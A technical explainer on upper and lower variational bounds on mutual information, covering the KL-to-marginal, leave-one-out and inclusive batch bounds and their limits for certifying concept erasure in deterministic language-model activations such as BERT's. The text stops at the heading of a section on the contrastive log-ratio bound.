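# Upper bounds on mutual information that need a known conditional density, and why they do not reach deterministic activations

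## What would an upper bound on mutual information tell us about an erased concept?

Mutual information measures how much knowing one random variable reduces uncertainty about another. Machine-learning researchers use it to study how much information a neural network's internal state contains about the network's input. An upper bound on mutual information is a number that the true value cannot exceed. It is most useful when someone has tried to remove information from a representation and wants to show that little of it remains. However, computing the usual upper bounds requires evaluating the probability density of one variable given the other.

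### The setting

A short biography X has a label C for some concept, such as the gender of the person it describes. A language model turns the text into a vector of numbers, the activation Z = f(X). In BERT, a small model that much of this literature uses, the vector has 768 entries. The function f involves no randomness, so the same text always gives the same Z. Before any erasure, the label is very easy to predict from Z. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) predicted gender from BERT's vectors with 99.4% accuracy on Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 web biographies.

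Concept erasure means changing Z so that nobody can recover a chosen label from it. An eraser is a function g that replaces Z with g(Z). For example, an eraser for gender should remove gender and keep everything else, such as the person's profession. Engineers use erasure to keep a sensitive attribute out of later decisions, and researchers use it to test whether a model relies on a concept. When g is deterministic, g(f(X)) is still a function of the text, so Z can stand for the activation before or after erasure.

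### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

The entropy of the label measures how uncertain it is before anyone looks at the activation:

H(C) = − Σ p(c) log p(c)

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. A balanced binary label has an entropy of ln 2 = 0.693 nats. The gender label in Bias in Bios, which is split roughly 54 to 46, has an entropy of 0.690 nats. The conditional entropy H(C|Z) is the average uncertainty about C that remains once Z is known.

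The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(p||q) compares two distributions, p and q, by averaging log(p/q) under p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are the same. For example, if seeing an activation shifts the odds on a balanced label from 50:50 to 90:10, the divergence of the new distribution from the old is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.368 nats.

Mutual information is the average of such shifts over all activations, which equals the average drop in uncertainty:

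I(C;Z) = H(C) − H(C|Z) = E[KL(p(c|z)||p(c))]

The mutual information is 0.368 nats if every activation moves the odds to 90:10 in one direction or the other, and 0.020 nats if every activation moves them only to 60:40. The mutual information is zero exactly when C and Z are independent, meaning the activations have the same distribution for every label.

There are two ways to write the quantity as the average of a log-ratio:

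I(C;Z) = E[log p(z|c)/p(z)] = E[log p(c|z)/p(c)]

By Bayes' rule the two ratios are equal for every pair of label and activation, but they require different probabilities. The form on the right needs p(c|z), the probability of the label given the activation, which a classifier approximates. The form on the left needs the label-conditional density p(z|c), over all texts with label c, and the marginal p(z), over all texts. In *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) built their upper bounds from the left-hand form and noted that these require a known conditional density, while most lower bounds do not.

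Questions about the whole text, not just its label, involve a third conditional, the input-conditional density p(z|x). It describes the activation for one particular text, and it exists only if the network, or something after it, is random. Many results hold for both the text X and the label C, so we write them for a pair (U, Z), where U can be either one.

The choice of U makes a large difference. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) derives the gap between I(X;Z) and I(C;Z). The information that Z carries about the text and label together is I(C;Z) + I(X;Z|C), which equals I(X;Z) because the label reaches the activation only through the text. An upper bound on I(X;Z) is therefore also an upper bound on I(C;Z). The excess, I(X;Z|C), is the information Z carries about the text beyond the label, which a good eraser should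 keep. The more of it the eraser keeps, the looser the bound on I(C;Z) becomes. The paper nonetheless constrained a bound of this kind in training and found it effective at limiting differences between demographic groups in later tasks.

### Why a lower bound cannot certify an erasure

The standard tool for finding a concept in a representation is a probe: a classifier q(c|z) that a researcher trains to predict the label from the activation. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, showed that a probe yields a lower bound on mutual information. Insert q into the definition of conditional entropy and it splits in two:

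H(C|Z) = E[−log q(c|z)] − E[KL(p(c|z)||q(c|z))]

The first term is the probe's expected cross-entropy, which is the ordinary classification loss. The second is the KL divergence between the true conditional probabilities and the probe's. Because a KL divergence cannot be negative, the loss is at least H(C|Z), so I(C;Z) is at least H(C) minus the loss. A probe with lower loss gives a tighter bound, so Pimentel and colleagues concluded that one should always use the best probe available, however complex.

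If a probe's expected loss on a balanced binary label C is 0.50 nats, Z contains at least 0.193 nats of information about C. If the loss is 0.693 nats, the same as guessing, the bound is only I(C;Z) ≥ 0, which holds for any two variables. The information may be gone, or the probe may have failed to extract it. Only the KL term distinguishes these cases, and computing it requires knowing p(c|z).

The KL term can be large in practice. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) trained fresh probes for toxicity on activations that an earlier steering method, MiMiC, had altered with an invertible map. These probes reached 71.3% accuracy. After the researchers applied the map's exact inverse, newly trained probes reached 84.9%. An invertible map doesn't change mutual information, so the first probes had missed much of the information about toxicity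 in the altered activations.

An upper bound would limit how accurately any probe could predict the concept, including probes nobody has built yet. Fano's inequality, a textbook result that relates conditional entropy to error rates, converts the bound into a cap on accuracy. If C is a balanced binary label and I(C;Z) ≤ ε, the error rate e of any classifier that predicts C from Z must satisfy h(e) ≥ ln 2 − ε, where h(e) is the entropy in nats of a coin that lands heads with probability e. A bound of 0.131 nats caps accuracy at 75%, 0.020 nats at 60%, and 0.005 nats at about 55%.

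Even a proof that the mutual information is zero would show only that the concept C can't be predicted better than chance from the activation alone. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives an example. Let C and another attribute W be independent fair coin flips, and let the erased activation be 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The activation alone is independent of C, yet anyone who also knows W can work out C with certainty.

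### The ceilings that always hold

Some upper bounds need no density at all:

I(C;Z) ≤ I(C;X) ≤ H(C)

The right-hand inequality holds because the conditional entropy of a discrete label cannot be negative, so a representation cannot carry more information about C than the entropy of C. *Beyond Homophily* (2026), a paper on reconstructing graphs from learned representations, proves the inequality for its own variables and gives the condition for equality. A representation reaches the bound only if it determines the label completely.

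The left-hand inequality is the data-processing inequality. The label influences the activation only through the text, and no function of the text can contain more information about the label than the text does. The same rule applies to the eraser, so erasure never increases the information, and I(C;g(Z)) ≤ I(C;Z).

These ceilings are useless for judging an erasure, because neither H(C) nor I(C;X) depends on Z. For gender in Bias in Bios, the entropy ceiling is 0.690 nats both before and after erasure, and it would be the same if the eraser replaced every vector with zeros. Judging an erasure requires a bound that depends on the erased activations and falls when they lose information.

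Before erasure, the middle ceiling may be exact. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that no two sentences share an embedding, which is plausible for vectors of real numbers, and concluded that BERT's embeddings contain exactly as much information about a linguistic label as the original sentence. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) called this conclusion unintuitive and attributed it to the definition of mutual information, which presupposes that the true distribution is known. They proposed a different quantity for an agent who must learn from finite data. The strict definition sets a high standard of proof, but it is arguably the right one for erasure, because the worry is that a reader may know more, or have a better classifier, than the person who ran the tests.

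### Bounds in expectation and estimates from samples

An inequality such as "I(C;Z) is at least H(C) minus the loss" concerns expectations over the whole population of texts, but researchers can only compute an average over N examples. This average converges to the expectation as N grows, but it can be too high or too low at any finite N. An estimate of an upper bound may therefore fall below the true mutual information, and an estimate of a lower bound may exceed it. Similarly, when Pimentel and colleagues subtracted one estimated information from another, the result could be negative even though the true difference could not.

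Fresh data and a confidence interval can manage this kind of sampling noise. A worse problem is that replacing an expectation with a sample average can produce an estimate that is no longer a bound. Poole and colleagues discuss the Donsker–Varadhan bound, a lower bound that contains the logarithm of an expectation. The popular estimator MINE puts a sample average inside the logarithm, so its estimates are neither an upper nor a lower bound on mutual information.

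Erasers have the same problem with new data. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that the guarantees of linear erasers hold for the sample used to fit them. On other samples, the class means can still differ. When the concept signal is strong, the squared size of this difference, in suitably rescaled coordinates, scales with d/n, where d is the dimension of the vectors and n is the number of fitting examples.

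Accuracy, which most papers report, is an even less direct measure of mutual information. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) derives limits on the information estimate that a probe with a given accuracy can produce. For a balanced binary label and 50% accuracy, the limit is 0.347 nats, half the label's entropy. This limit applies to the probe's estimate, not to the true mutual information.

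### How recent papers define erasure, and what they measure

Papers from 2025 and 2026 largely share the goal of zero mutual information between the concept and the erased representation. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) calls an eraser perfect if I(C;Z) = 0. Simai and colleagues also require that no other representation satisfying this equation retain more of the original vector. Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, requires the erased vectors to have the same distribution for every label, and identifies this with zero mutual information. Saillenfest and Lemberger had already trained a projection towards that condition. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, aim at statistical independence, which is equivalent to zero mutual information, by minimising HSIC, a kernel-based measure of dependence.

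The evaluations use probes instead of an upper bound on I(C;Z). *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* notes that mutual information is hard to estimate from finite samples. On synthetic data it instead reports V-information, the information that a restricted class of classifiers can extract, and describes this as a strong lower bound. Saillenfest counts an erasure as successful when a neural-network probe is no more accurate than always guessing the most common label, but acknowledges that the practical algorithm cannot guarantee perfectly matching distributions. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, measured leakage with probes across 119 settings and 13 language models. Their method retrains its own internal probe every eight rounds, because a new probe can detect remaining information that the old one no longer detects.

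Saillenfest and Lemberger report accuracy alongside minimum description length, which measures how much effort a probe needs to reach its performance. On Bias in Bios, the two measures rank the erasers differently. One version of their eraser reduced gender accuracy to 54.1%, close to the 53.5% expected from guessing, while the older method FaRM left it at 58.8%. But FaRM did better by description length, with 236.9 kilobits against 193.5 (higher is better). An upper bound on mutual information would limit how much information about gender either measure could be missing, though it would not settle which measure is preferable.

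Results also vary with the evaluator. Saillenfest and Lemberger found that another older method, KRaM, left gender accuracy on Bias in Bios about three points above chance. Akbari and colleagues tested several older erasers, including KRaM, and took the highest accuracy among several nonlinear probes. Even the best of these erasers left accuracy eight points above chance on the same dataset, and up to 14 points above in other settings. The two teams trained the erasers separately, so the difference may not be due entirely to the probes.

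*Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), which deals with image generators, gives an upper bound on the mutual information of ln 2 minus the average uncertainty of a classifier's predictions. The theorem requires the Bayes-optimal classifier, whose outputs are the true probabilities p(c|z). The inequality fails with a trained network, because a network that answers 50:50 to every image makes the formula zero, whatever the images contain.

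Simai and colleagues searched most thoroughly for information left after erasure, using three kinds of probe. On a dataset of tweets with balanced dialect labels, a simple nearest-neighbour classifier reached 57.3% accuracy, while a four-layer neural network reached 52.9%. On a second tweet dataset, where 63.1% of the examples share one label, all three kinds of probe came within about a percentage point of the accuracy of always guessing that label. The team also ran a permutation test, which shuffles the labels many times to check whether the measured dependence could be due to chance. With 1,000 examples from the second dataset, the test rejected independence in none of 20 subsamples. With 5,000 examples, it did so in 10 of 20, where chance alone would give about one. The erased vectors therefore still contained some information about the label, even though the probes could do hardly better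 than guess.

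## How does a known conditional density give an upper bound?

An upper bound on mutual information can be computed once the conditional density p(z|u) is known, meaning that p(z|u) can be evaluated for any z and u. A typical case is a stochastic encoder that computes a mean vector from its input and adds Gaussian noise of a set size. Given the input, the encoder's output Z has a Gaussian density with a known mean and width.

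Computing the mutual information requires the marginal p(z) as well as the conditional density p(z|u). The marginal is the average of p(z|u) over the population of u, which nobody can compute exactly for all possible texts or images. The KL-to-marginal bound replaces p(z) with a density q(z) that the researcher chooses, called the variational marginal.

### The identity behind the bound

The derivation starts from the form of mutual information with p(z|u) in the numerator. Multiplying and dividing the ratio by q(z) changes nothing, and the logarithm then splits in two:

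I(U;Z) = E[log p(z|u)/p(z)]

= E[log p(z|u)/q(z)] − E[log p(z)/q(z)]

= E[KL(p(z|u)||q(z))] − KL(p(z)||q(z))

For a fixed u, the average of log p(z|u)/q(z) over z drawn from p(z|u) is a KL divergence by definition, and the outer expectation averages it over u. The other log-ratio does not involve u, so its average depends only on the marginal, and it is a KL divergence too. Moving it to the other side gives the identity:

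E[KL(p(z|u)||q(z))] = I(U;Z) + KL(p(z)||q(z))

Poole and colleagues derive the bound this way and then drop the last term, which cannot be negative:

I(U;Z) ≤ E[KL(p(z|u)||q(z))]

Every normalised density q gives a valid bound, however poorly it approximates the true marginal. If q is zero somewhere that Z can fall, the bound is infinite and therefore uninformative. If q is not normalised, the bound can fail. For example, if q were twice the true marginal, it would integrate to 2 and the formula would give I(U;Z) − ln 2, which is too low.

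The bound exceeds the true mutual information by KL(p(z)||q(z)), so it is tight only when q equals the true marginal. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) therefore writes mutual information as the minimum of the bound over all q. In practice, researchers search a limited family, such as all Gaussians. The smallest achievable gap is then the smallest KL divergence from p(z) to any member of the family, as *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (2021) points out.

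A low value of the bound means that Z contains little information about U, but a high value doesn't necessarily mean that Z contains much. If the bound were zero, every conditional density would have to equal q, so Z would be independent of U. But suppose p(z|u) is a Gaussian with mean 3 and variance 1 for every u. Then Z contains no information about U, yet a standard normal q gives a bound of 4.5 nats.

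The upper bound still holds if the marginal is approximated, but the proof requires the exact conditional density p(z|u). If a fitted density replaces p(z|u), the result can be above or below the true mutual information, as *CLUB* (2020) acknowledges for its own estimator.

### A Gaussian example

Let U be drawn from N(0,3), where the second number is the variance, and let Z be U plus independent noise from N(0,1). Then p(z|u) is N(u,1), and the true marginal of Z is N(0,4). For Gaussians, the mutual information is half the natural log of the ratio of total variance to noise variance, which here is ½ ln 4 = 0.693 nats.

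Suppose the researcher doesn't know the marginal and tries q = N(0,s). The KL divergence from N(u,1) to N(0,s) is ½[ln s + (1 + u²)/s − 1]. Since u² averages 3, the bound is:

½[ln s + 4/s − 1]

| Variational marginal q | Bound (nats) | Gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| N(0,1) | 1.500 | 0.807 |
| N(0,3) | 0.716 | 0.023 |
| N(0,4), the true marginal | 0.693 | 0 |
| N(0,5) | 0.705 | 0.012 |
| N(0,16) | 1.011 | 0.318 |

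If q is the standard normal, a common default, the bound is more than twice the true value. A q that is too narrow loosens the bound more than one that is too wide by the same factor, because samples then fall where q has very little density.

Gaps add up across independent coordinates, so even the small one-dimensional gap with N(0,5) can matter in high dimensions. A vector with 768 such coordinates, the size of a BERT activation, would have a total gap of 8.9 nats. That far exceeds the entropy of any binary label, so the bound can be useless for such a label.

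### Why a guess in the numerator gives a lower bound

Barber and Agakov (2003), in *The IM Algorithm*, used the other form of mutual information, with p(u|z) in the numerator and p(u) in the denominator. They replaced p(u|z) with a guess q(u|z):

I(U;Z) = E[log q(u|z)/p(u)] + E[KL(p(u|z)||q(u|z))]

Dropping the KL term leaves a lower bound, and the probe's bound is the special case where U is the label C.

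Both bounds rely on the fact that, on average, a wrong density assigns a lower log-density to the samples than the true one does. The KL-to-marginal bound has its guess q(z) in the denominator, so it subtracts log q(z), which is too small on average, and the result is too high. The Barber–Agakov bound instead adds log q(u|z), because its guess is in the numerator, so the result is too low.

In the Gaussian example, the true distribution of U given Z is N(3z/4, 3/4). Guessing N(z, 1) instead, which ignores that U clusters around zero, gives a lower bound of ½ ln 3 = 0.549 nats. Together with the upper bound from q = N(0, 5), this places the mutual information between 0.549 and 0.705 nats without using the true marginal of Z or the true distribution of U given Z.

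*Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (2019) describes the difference between the lower and upper bounds in terms of density ratios. Over independent pairs of u and z, the true ratio p(u|z)/p(u) averages 1, and so does q(u|z)/p(u) for every normalised q. Any positive ratio with this property gives a lower bound. The ratio p(z|u)/q(z) in the upper bound does not have this property, because its average over independent pairs is above 1 unless q is the true marginal.

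The upper bound needs p(z|u), while the lower bound needs the entropy of U. That entropy is easy to estimate when U is a label with a few values, but Poole and colleagues note that it is often unknown for high-dimensional data. The lower bound can still rank two representations of the same data, because the unknown entropy is the same for both.

Embeddings can also lack a density and a finite entropy, because their vectors may occupy a set of zero volume. *Self-Supervised Collapse Prevention with Score-Based Entropy Maximization* (2026) adds Gaussian noise to one embedding in a pair, which gives that embedding both, and applies the Barber–Agakov bound to the resulting pair. Adding noise cannot increase the mutual information, so the result is also a lower bound for the original pair.

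### How to choose q

The simplest choice is a fixed standard normal. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, used one in 256 dimensions, with an encoder that outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate. The KL divergence for one input then has a closed form:

½ Σ (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

A fixed q works well as a training penalty because training pushes the encoder's outputs towards the standard normal, which makes the true marginal more like q. If the representation is already trained and we only want to measure it, its marginal is fixed, and the gap may be large.

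The alternative is to learn q. E[log p(z|u)] does not depend on q, so minimising the bound means maximising E[log q(z)]. This is ordinary maximum-likelihood density estimation and requires only samples of Z. The model can be a Gaussian with a fitted mean and covariance, or a normalising flow, which is a neural network that reshapes a simple density and computes how much this stretches volume. The model must be normalised, and we must be able to evaluate log q(z).

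A learned mixture is a natural choice because the true marginal is a mixture of the conditional densities. One such mixture, the VampPrior, averages p(z|u) over invented inputs u, which are learned in training along with their weights. A batch of real inputs can replace the invented ones.

*Fixing a Broken ELBO* (Alemi, Poole and colleagues, 2017) compared a fixed Gaussian, a flow and the VampPrior as marginals on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The researchers trained 12 combinations of encoder, decoder and marginal in 209 runs, and found no systematic benefit from the more complex marginals across the trade-off between compression and reconstruction. All the models did badly when the representation had to retain most of the image. The researchers attributed this to marginals that were still too weak.

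In their experiments, one model with a VampPrior reconstructed images almost perfectly, and its bound was 156 nats. But their best model of the images implied that the entropy of the data, H(X), was at most about 80.2 nats. The mutual information cannot exceed H(X), so for this representation H(X) was a tighter upper bound than the one from the learned mixture, by at least about 76 nats.

### Why the final estimate needs fresh samples

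The guarantee applies to any q chosen before the evaluation samples are drawn. Fitting q to the same samples used to compute the bound makes q match them better than it matches the population. The average of log q(z) is then too high, and since the formula subtracts it, the estimate is too low.

In the Gaussian example, suppose a researcher fits the mean and variance of q to ten samples of Z by maximum likelihood. Over many repetitions, the bound averages 0.583 nats when computed on those same ten samples, which is below the true value of 0.693. It averages 0.869 nats when computed on fresh samples, because the poor fit then makes the bound looser rather than invalid.

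The problem gets worse as q becomes more flexible. When the model family is correct and there are many samples, the error from reusing samples is about the number of fitted parameters divided by twice the number of samples. A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix in 768 dimensions has 296,064 parameters. With 400,000 samples, about the size of Bias in Bios, the estimate would be about 0.37 nats too low, which is more than half the entropy of the dataset's gender label.

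The Barber–Agakov lower bound needs the same precaution, but there reusing samples makes the estimate too high. *LMC-induced Perturbations in the Milky Way Halo II* (2026), an astronomy paper, uses this bound to compare summaries of simulated data by how much they reveal about four physical parameters. The paper fits the guessed density on 1,663 simulations and evaluates the bound on 185 others.

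An average over fresh samples still has sampling error. With q = N(0,5) in the Gaussian example, the average of the log-ratio over 1,000 samples has a standard error of 0.025 nats. This is about twice the gap between the bound and the true mutual information, so roughly a third of such estimates would fall below the true value. The upper end of a confidence interval is therefore safer to report than the average.

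*Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2019) fits q with K steps of gradient descent, then averages over N samples drawn from a model of the experiment. It separates the resulting error into three parts. Sampling noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and the error from incomplete fitting shrinks as K grows, provided the optimisation converges. The third part is the gap left by the best q in the chosen family, which remains however large N and K are. In one test, the estimates were most accurate when fitting used between half and nine-tenths of the computation.

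The paper also measured accuracy in two problems with a known conditional density, giving each method the same computing budget. One concerned the sizes of the two groups in an A/B test, and the other consumer preferences. The table gives the square root of the average squared bias, in nats. Nested Monte Carlo, the established method, estimates the marginal separately for each outcome by averaging over random parameter values.

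| Method | A/B test | Consumer preferences |
|---|---|---|
| KL-to-marginal bound | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Barber–Agakov lower bound | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Nested Monte Carlo | 2.17 | 0.28 |

Neither variational bound was better in both problems. The lower bound did better in the A/B test, and the authors suggest this was because it only required a density over the two unknown parameters, while the outcome had ten dimensions. The same reasoning counts against the upper bound for neural activations, where q must describe hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

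### Where the bound comes from

The identity is much older than its use in machine learning. Yang, Collins and colleagues (2017), in *Beta-Beta Bounds*, call it the golden formula, or Topsøe's identity after a 1967 paper by Flemming Topsøe. Information theorists have long used it to put an upper bound on the capacity of a noisy channel, which is the highest mutual information that any input distribution can achieve. They choose a convenient output distribution and drop the negative KL term, as in the derivation of the KL-to-marginal bound.

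When U takes only a few values, the identity is also known as the compensation identity. *Strongly Convex Divergences* (2020) writes it for distributions P₁, …, Pₙ with weights tᵢ and mixture P:

Σ tᵢ KL(Pᵢ||Q) = KL(P||Q) + Σ tᵢ KL(Pᵢ||P)

If Pᵢ is the distribution of an activation for label i and the weights are the label frequencies, the last sum is I(C;Z). When there are two equally common labels, this sum is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their distributions, a standard measure of how far apart they are.

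*An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) notes that the compensation identity holds on any measurable space, so it does not require densities. Densities are used to compute its terms. The golden formula is also still used in pure theory, for instance as a lemma in *Functional inequalities from the fundamental limits of Bayesian estimation* (2026).

*The IM Algorithm* by Barber and Agakov derives only the lower bound, although machine-learning papers often credit them with the upper bound, as Poole and colleagues do. Barber and Agakov wanted to maximise the information sent through a noisy channel, which calls for a lower bound.

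Alemi, Fischer and colleagues also wanted to limit information. They trained a network to predict a label from Z while penalising the KL-to-marginal bound on I(X;Z), so that the network would discard details of the input it didn't need. On MNIST, a network trained this way had an error rate of 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary deterministic network.

Alemi, Poole and colleagues named the bound the rate, a term from data compression. The rate is the average number of extra bits needed to encode samples from the encoder with a code optimized for q rather than one optimized for p(z|x). The name is slightly misleading because no efficient compressor can achieve this rate in general, as *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* notes. For a discrete Z, simply encoding it with a code built for q takes H(Z|X) more bits than the bound. Other papers call the same quantity the variational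 upper bound, or VUB.

### Where the conditional density is known

**Stochastic encoders.** Here U is the input X, and the designer of the network chooses the noise. *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) uses the bound to limit the information in the messages agents send one another. In *Hyper-VIB* (2025), the noise comes from a communication channel instead. A device transmits a feature vector computed from its input, and the receiver gets the vector plus Gaussian noise. The density is known as long as the real channel matches this model.

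In the MNIST experiments of Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, the best classifiers had an upper bound on I(X;Z) of roughly 10 to 100 bits. This bound usefully limits the information Z carries about the image. It does not further limit the information about the digit, which is already at most 3.3 bits because the label has ten possible values.

**Generative models** produce data x from a latent variable z, and in many of them the density of x given z is known. Alemi, Poole and colleagues bound the mutual information between z and x from above by approximating the marginal density of x. In early experiments, they noticed that this bound tended to be loose when the weight on the rate in training differed from its standard value of 1.

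*Normalizing Flow Maps* (2026) uses the identity to reduce the KL term that other researchers discard as a gap. Here the term measures the mismatch between a model and the marginal distribution of intermediate states in a generative process. A loss based on the distribution of each state given an endpoint is easier to compute. By the identity, this loss equals the KL term plus a mutual information that does not depend on the model, so minimising the loss also minimises the KL term, provided the mutual information is finite on average.

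A statistical model often has an explicit likelihood, which gives the probability of each outcome for given values of the unknown parameters. If U is the parameters and Z is the outcome, their mutual information measures how much an experiment is expected to reveal about the parameters. *Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* uses the upper bound to choose questions that reveal a simulated consumer's preferences. Over a sequence of experiments, the estimates approached the true parameter values faster than with random questions or nested Monte Carlo.

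The same paper describes a common case in which the conditional density is unknown. In a psychology study, a participant's answers may depend on both the trait of interest and the participant's own quirks. The model specifies the density of an answer given both, but the density given the trait alone is an average over all possible quirks, which is usually impossible to compute. The model can still generate answers, but the KL-to-marginal bound can't be used without that density.

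This difficulty arises with a concept label even when the encoder is stochastic. The input-conditional density p(z|x) is known, but the label-conditional density p(z|c) is the average of p(z|x) over all texts with label c. Computing that average exactly requires the distribution of those texts, and researchers have only a sample.

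## How can a batch of samples stand in for the marginal?

When the conditional density p(z|u) is known, we can build the q(z) in the KL-to-marginal bound without choosing a family of densities or training a model. The true marginal is the average of p(z|u) over the population of u, so the average over a random batch of u approximates it. For a stochastic text encoder, this requires a sample of texts, but not the probability of any text.

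### The leave-one-out bound

Draw K independent pairs (u₁, z₁), …, (u_K, z_K), where each zᵢ comes from p(z|uᵢ). To score pair i, average the conditional densities of the other K − 1 samples:

qᵢ(z) = 1/(K−1) Σ_{j≠i} p(z|uⱼ)

The leave-one-out bound of Poole and colleagues uses this density in the KL-to-marginal formula and averages over the batch:

I(U;Z) ≤ E[(1/K) Σᵢ log p(zᵢ|uᵢ)/qᵢ(zᵢ)]

To prove this, we fix the other K − 1 pairs. Then qᵢ is normalised, because it is an average of normalised densities, and it does not depend on pair i, so the KL-to-marginal bound holds for pair i. The bound holds for every choice of the other pairs, so it also holds on average over them. By the same identity as before, it exceeds the mutual information by E[KL(p(z)||qᵢ(z))].

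One batch provides the samples for both estimating the marginal and evaluating the bound. The upper-bound guarantee still holds because the density used to score each sample is built only from the other samples. Fitting q to the evaluation samples would lose this guarantee.

### Keeping the sample's own term

Suppose we average over the whole batch instead:

m(z) = (1/K) Σⱼ p(z|uⱼ)

This average includes p(zᵢ|uᵢ), which tends to be large because zᵢ came from that density. The denominator is therefore too large on average and the estimate too low, so the formula becomes a lower bound, called the inclusive batch bound.

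We can calculate the shortfall exactly. The log-ratio for one sample splits in two:

log p(zᵢ|uᵢ)/m(zᵢ) = log p(zᵢ|uᵢ)/p(zᵢ) − log m(zᵢ)/p(zᵢ)

The first part averages to I(U;Z). For the second part, hold u₁, …, u_K fixed and pick one of the K samples at random. Its z has density m, so the average of log m(z)/p(z) is KL(m||p). Therefore:

E[(1/K) Σᵢ log p(zᵢ|uᵢ)/m(zᵢ)] = I(U;Z) − E[KL(m(z)||p(z))]

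The inclusive bound cannot exceed ln K because m(zᵢ) is at least p(zᵢ|uᵢ)/K, which limits each log-ratio to ln K. In effect, the formula measures how well z identifies which of K inputs produced it, and the identity of that input carries at most ln K nats. The limit is 4.16 nats for a batch of 64 and 6.93 nats for a batch of 1,024.

Together the two formulas enclose the mutual information without any learned component. They are also closely tied within each batch. If the leave-one-out term for a sample is t, its inclusive term is:

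ln K − ln(1 + (K−1)e^(−t))

With K = 64, a leave-one-out term of 10 nats corresponds to an inclusive term of 4.156 nats, almost at the limit. A wide gap between the two estimates is therefore a sign that the batch is too small.

Using the wrong bound matters most in training, because an encoder that minimises the inclusive bound may lower the bound without losing much information. Poole and colleagues point out that earlier work on disentangled representations, which tries to make the coordinates of Z independent, minimised such a lower bound. Poole and colleagues instead used leave-one-out bounds on the information in each coordinate. On dSprites, a dataset of simple white shapes, the resulting representation separated position and scale, but not rotation.

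### How quickly the bounds tighten

For a fixed z, the ratio r = p(z|u)/p(z) averages 1 over the population of u. Write qᵢ(z)/p(z) as 1 + δ, where δ is the average of K − 1 independent deviations of r from 1. The excess of the leave-one-out bound is the average of −log(1 + δ), which is approximately −δ + δ²/2 when δ is small. The average of δ is zero, and the average of δ² is the variance of r divided by K − 1. Averaging over z as well gives:

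excess ≈ χ²/(2(K−1)), where χ² = E[(p(z|u)/p(z))²] − 1

The expectation in χ² is over independent draws of u and z. χ² is the chi-square divergence between the joint distribution and the product of the marginals, and it is zero only when U and Z are independent. By the same expansion, the inclusive bound falls short of the true value by about χ²/(2K), so to first order the true value lies midway between the two bounds, although the midpoint is not a bound.

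The expansion requires the ratio r to be well behaved. Goda, Hironaka and Iwamoto (2019) prove in *Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of expected information gains* that the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of averaged densities if certain moments of r and its logarithm are finite.

If U and Z are jointly Gaussian, χ² = e^(2I) − 1 in any number of dimensions. In the running example, where U has variance 3 and the noise has variance 1, the mutual information is 0.693 nats and χ² is 3. With a batch of 64, the upper bound is about 0.024 nats too high and the lower bound about 0.023 nats too low, according to the formula.

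Higher mutual information requires a much larger batch. Poole and colleagues used a test problem with two correlated 20-dimensional Gaussians, whose correlation sets the mutual information. At 2 nats, χ² is 53.6, and the formula gives an excess of 0.43 nats for a batch of 64. This estimate is rough because the expansion assumes that χ²/(K−1) is small, and here it is 0.85.

When the mutual information is 10 nats, the formula is useless because it gives an excess of about 3.9 million nats. The leave-one-out bound is only 34.4 nats for a batch of two, and a larger batch cannot make it looser. The lower bound does not help either, since it cannot exceed 4.16 nats with 64 samples.

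### When the other samples miss

Suppose U takes 1,000 equally likely values, and each value produces activations in a separate region, so the conditional densities do not overlap. Then Z determines U, and the mutual information is ln 1,000 ≈ 6.91 nats.

In a batch of 64, the leave-one-out density at zᵢ is zero unless one of the other 63 samples has the same value of U. The probability that none does is 0.999⁶³, or about 0.94, and in that case the log-ratio is infinite, so its expectation is infinite too. The inclusive bound remains finite but cannot exceed 4.16 nats. Here χ² is 999, so the first-order formula would put the excess at 7.9 nats, although the actual excess is infinite. A broad fixed density q would give a finite upper bound.

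With Gaussian noise the densities always overlap slightly, so the estimate is finite but can be enormous. A computer may also round every density in the average to zero and then fail when it takes the logarithm, a problem Goda and colleagues call arithmetic underflow. Working with log-densities avoids the rounding, but the estimates can still be enormous. Mixing a learned marginal into the batch average can keep the denominator away from zero.

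Foster, Jankowiak and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Stochastic Gradient Approach to Designing Bayesian-Optimal Experiments*, identify the same weakness in a related upper bound. When every sampled u misses the region that could have produced z, the average badly underestimates the marginal. They add the u that produced z to the samples, which gives a lower bound on the mutual information instead. They want the most informative experiment, so they can maximise this bound while optimising the design. Certifying that little information remains requires an upper bound, so this remedy does not work there.

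The required batch size K grows exponentially with the mutual information I. *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (Brekelmans, Huang and colleagues, 2023) treats both batch formulas as importance sampling, which estimates an average by drawing from a convenient distribution and reweighting the draws. Here u is drawn from its overall distribution p(u), while the values that matter for a given z follow p(u|z). The number of draws needed is on the order of the exponential of the KL divergence between these distributions. That divergence averages to the mutual information, so K has to be on the order of e^I.

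At 10 nats, the batch needs about 22,000 samples. For a stochastic encoder that kept 80 nats about each MNIST digit, it would need more than 10³⁴. 80 nats is close to the ceiling given by the best image model in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*.

### A batch of two: the contrastive log-ratio bound

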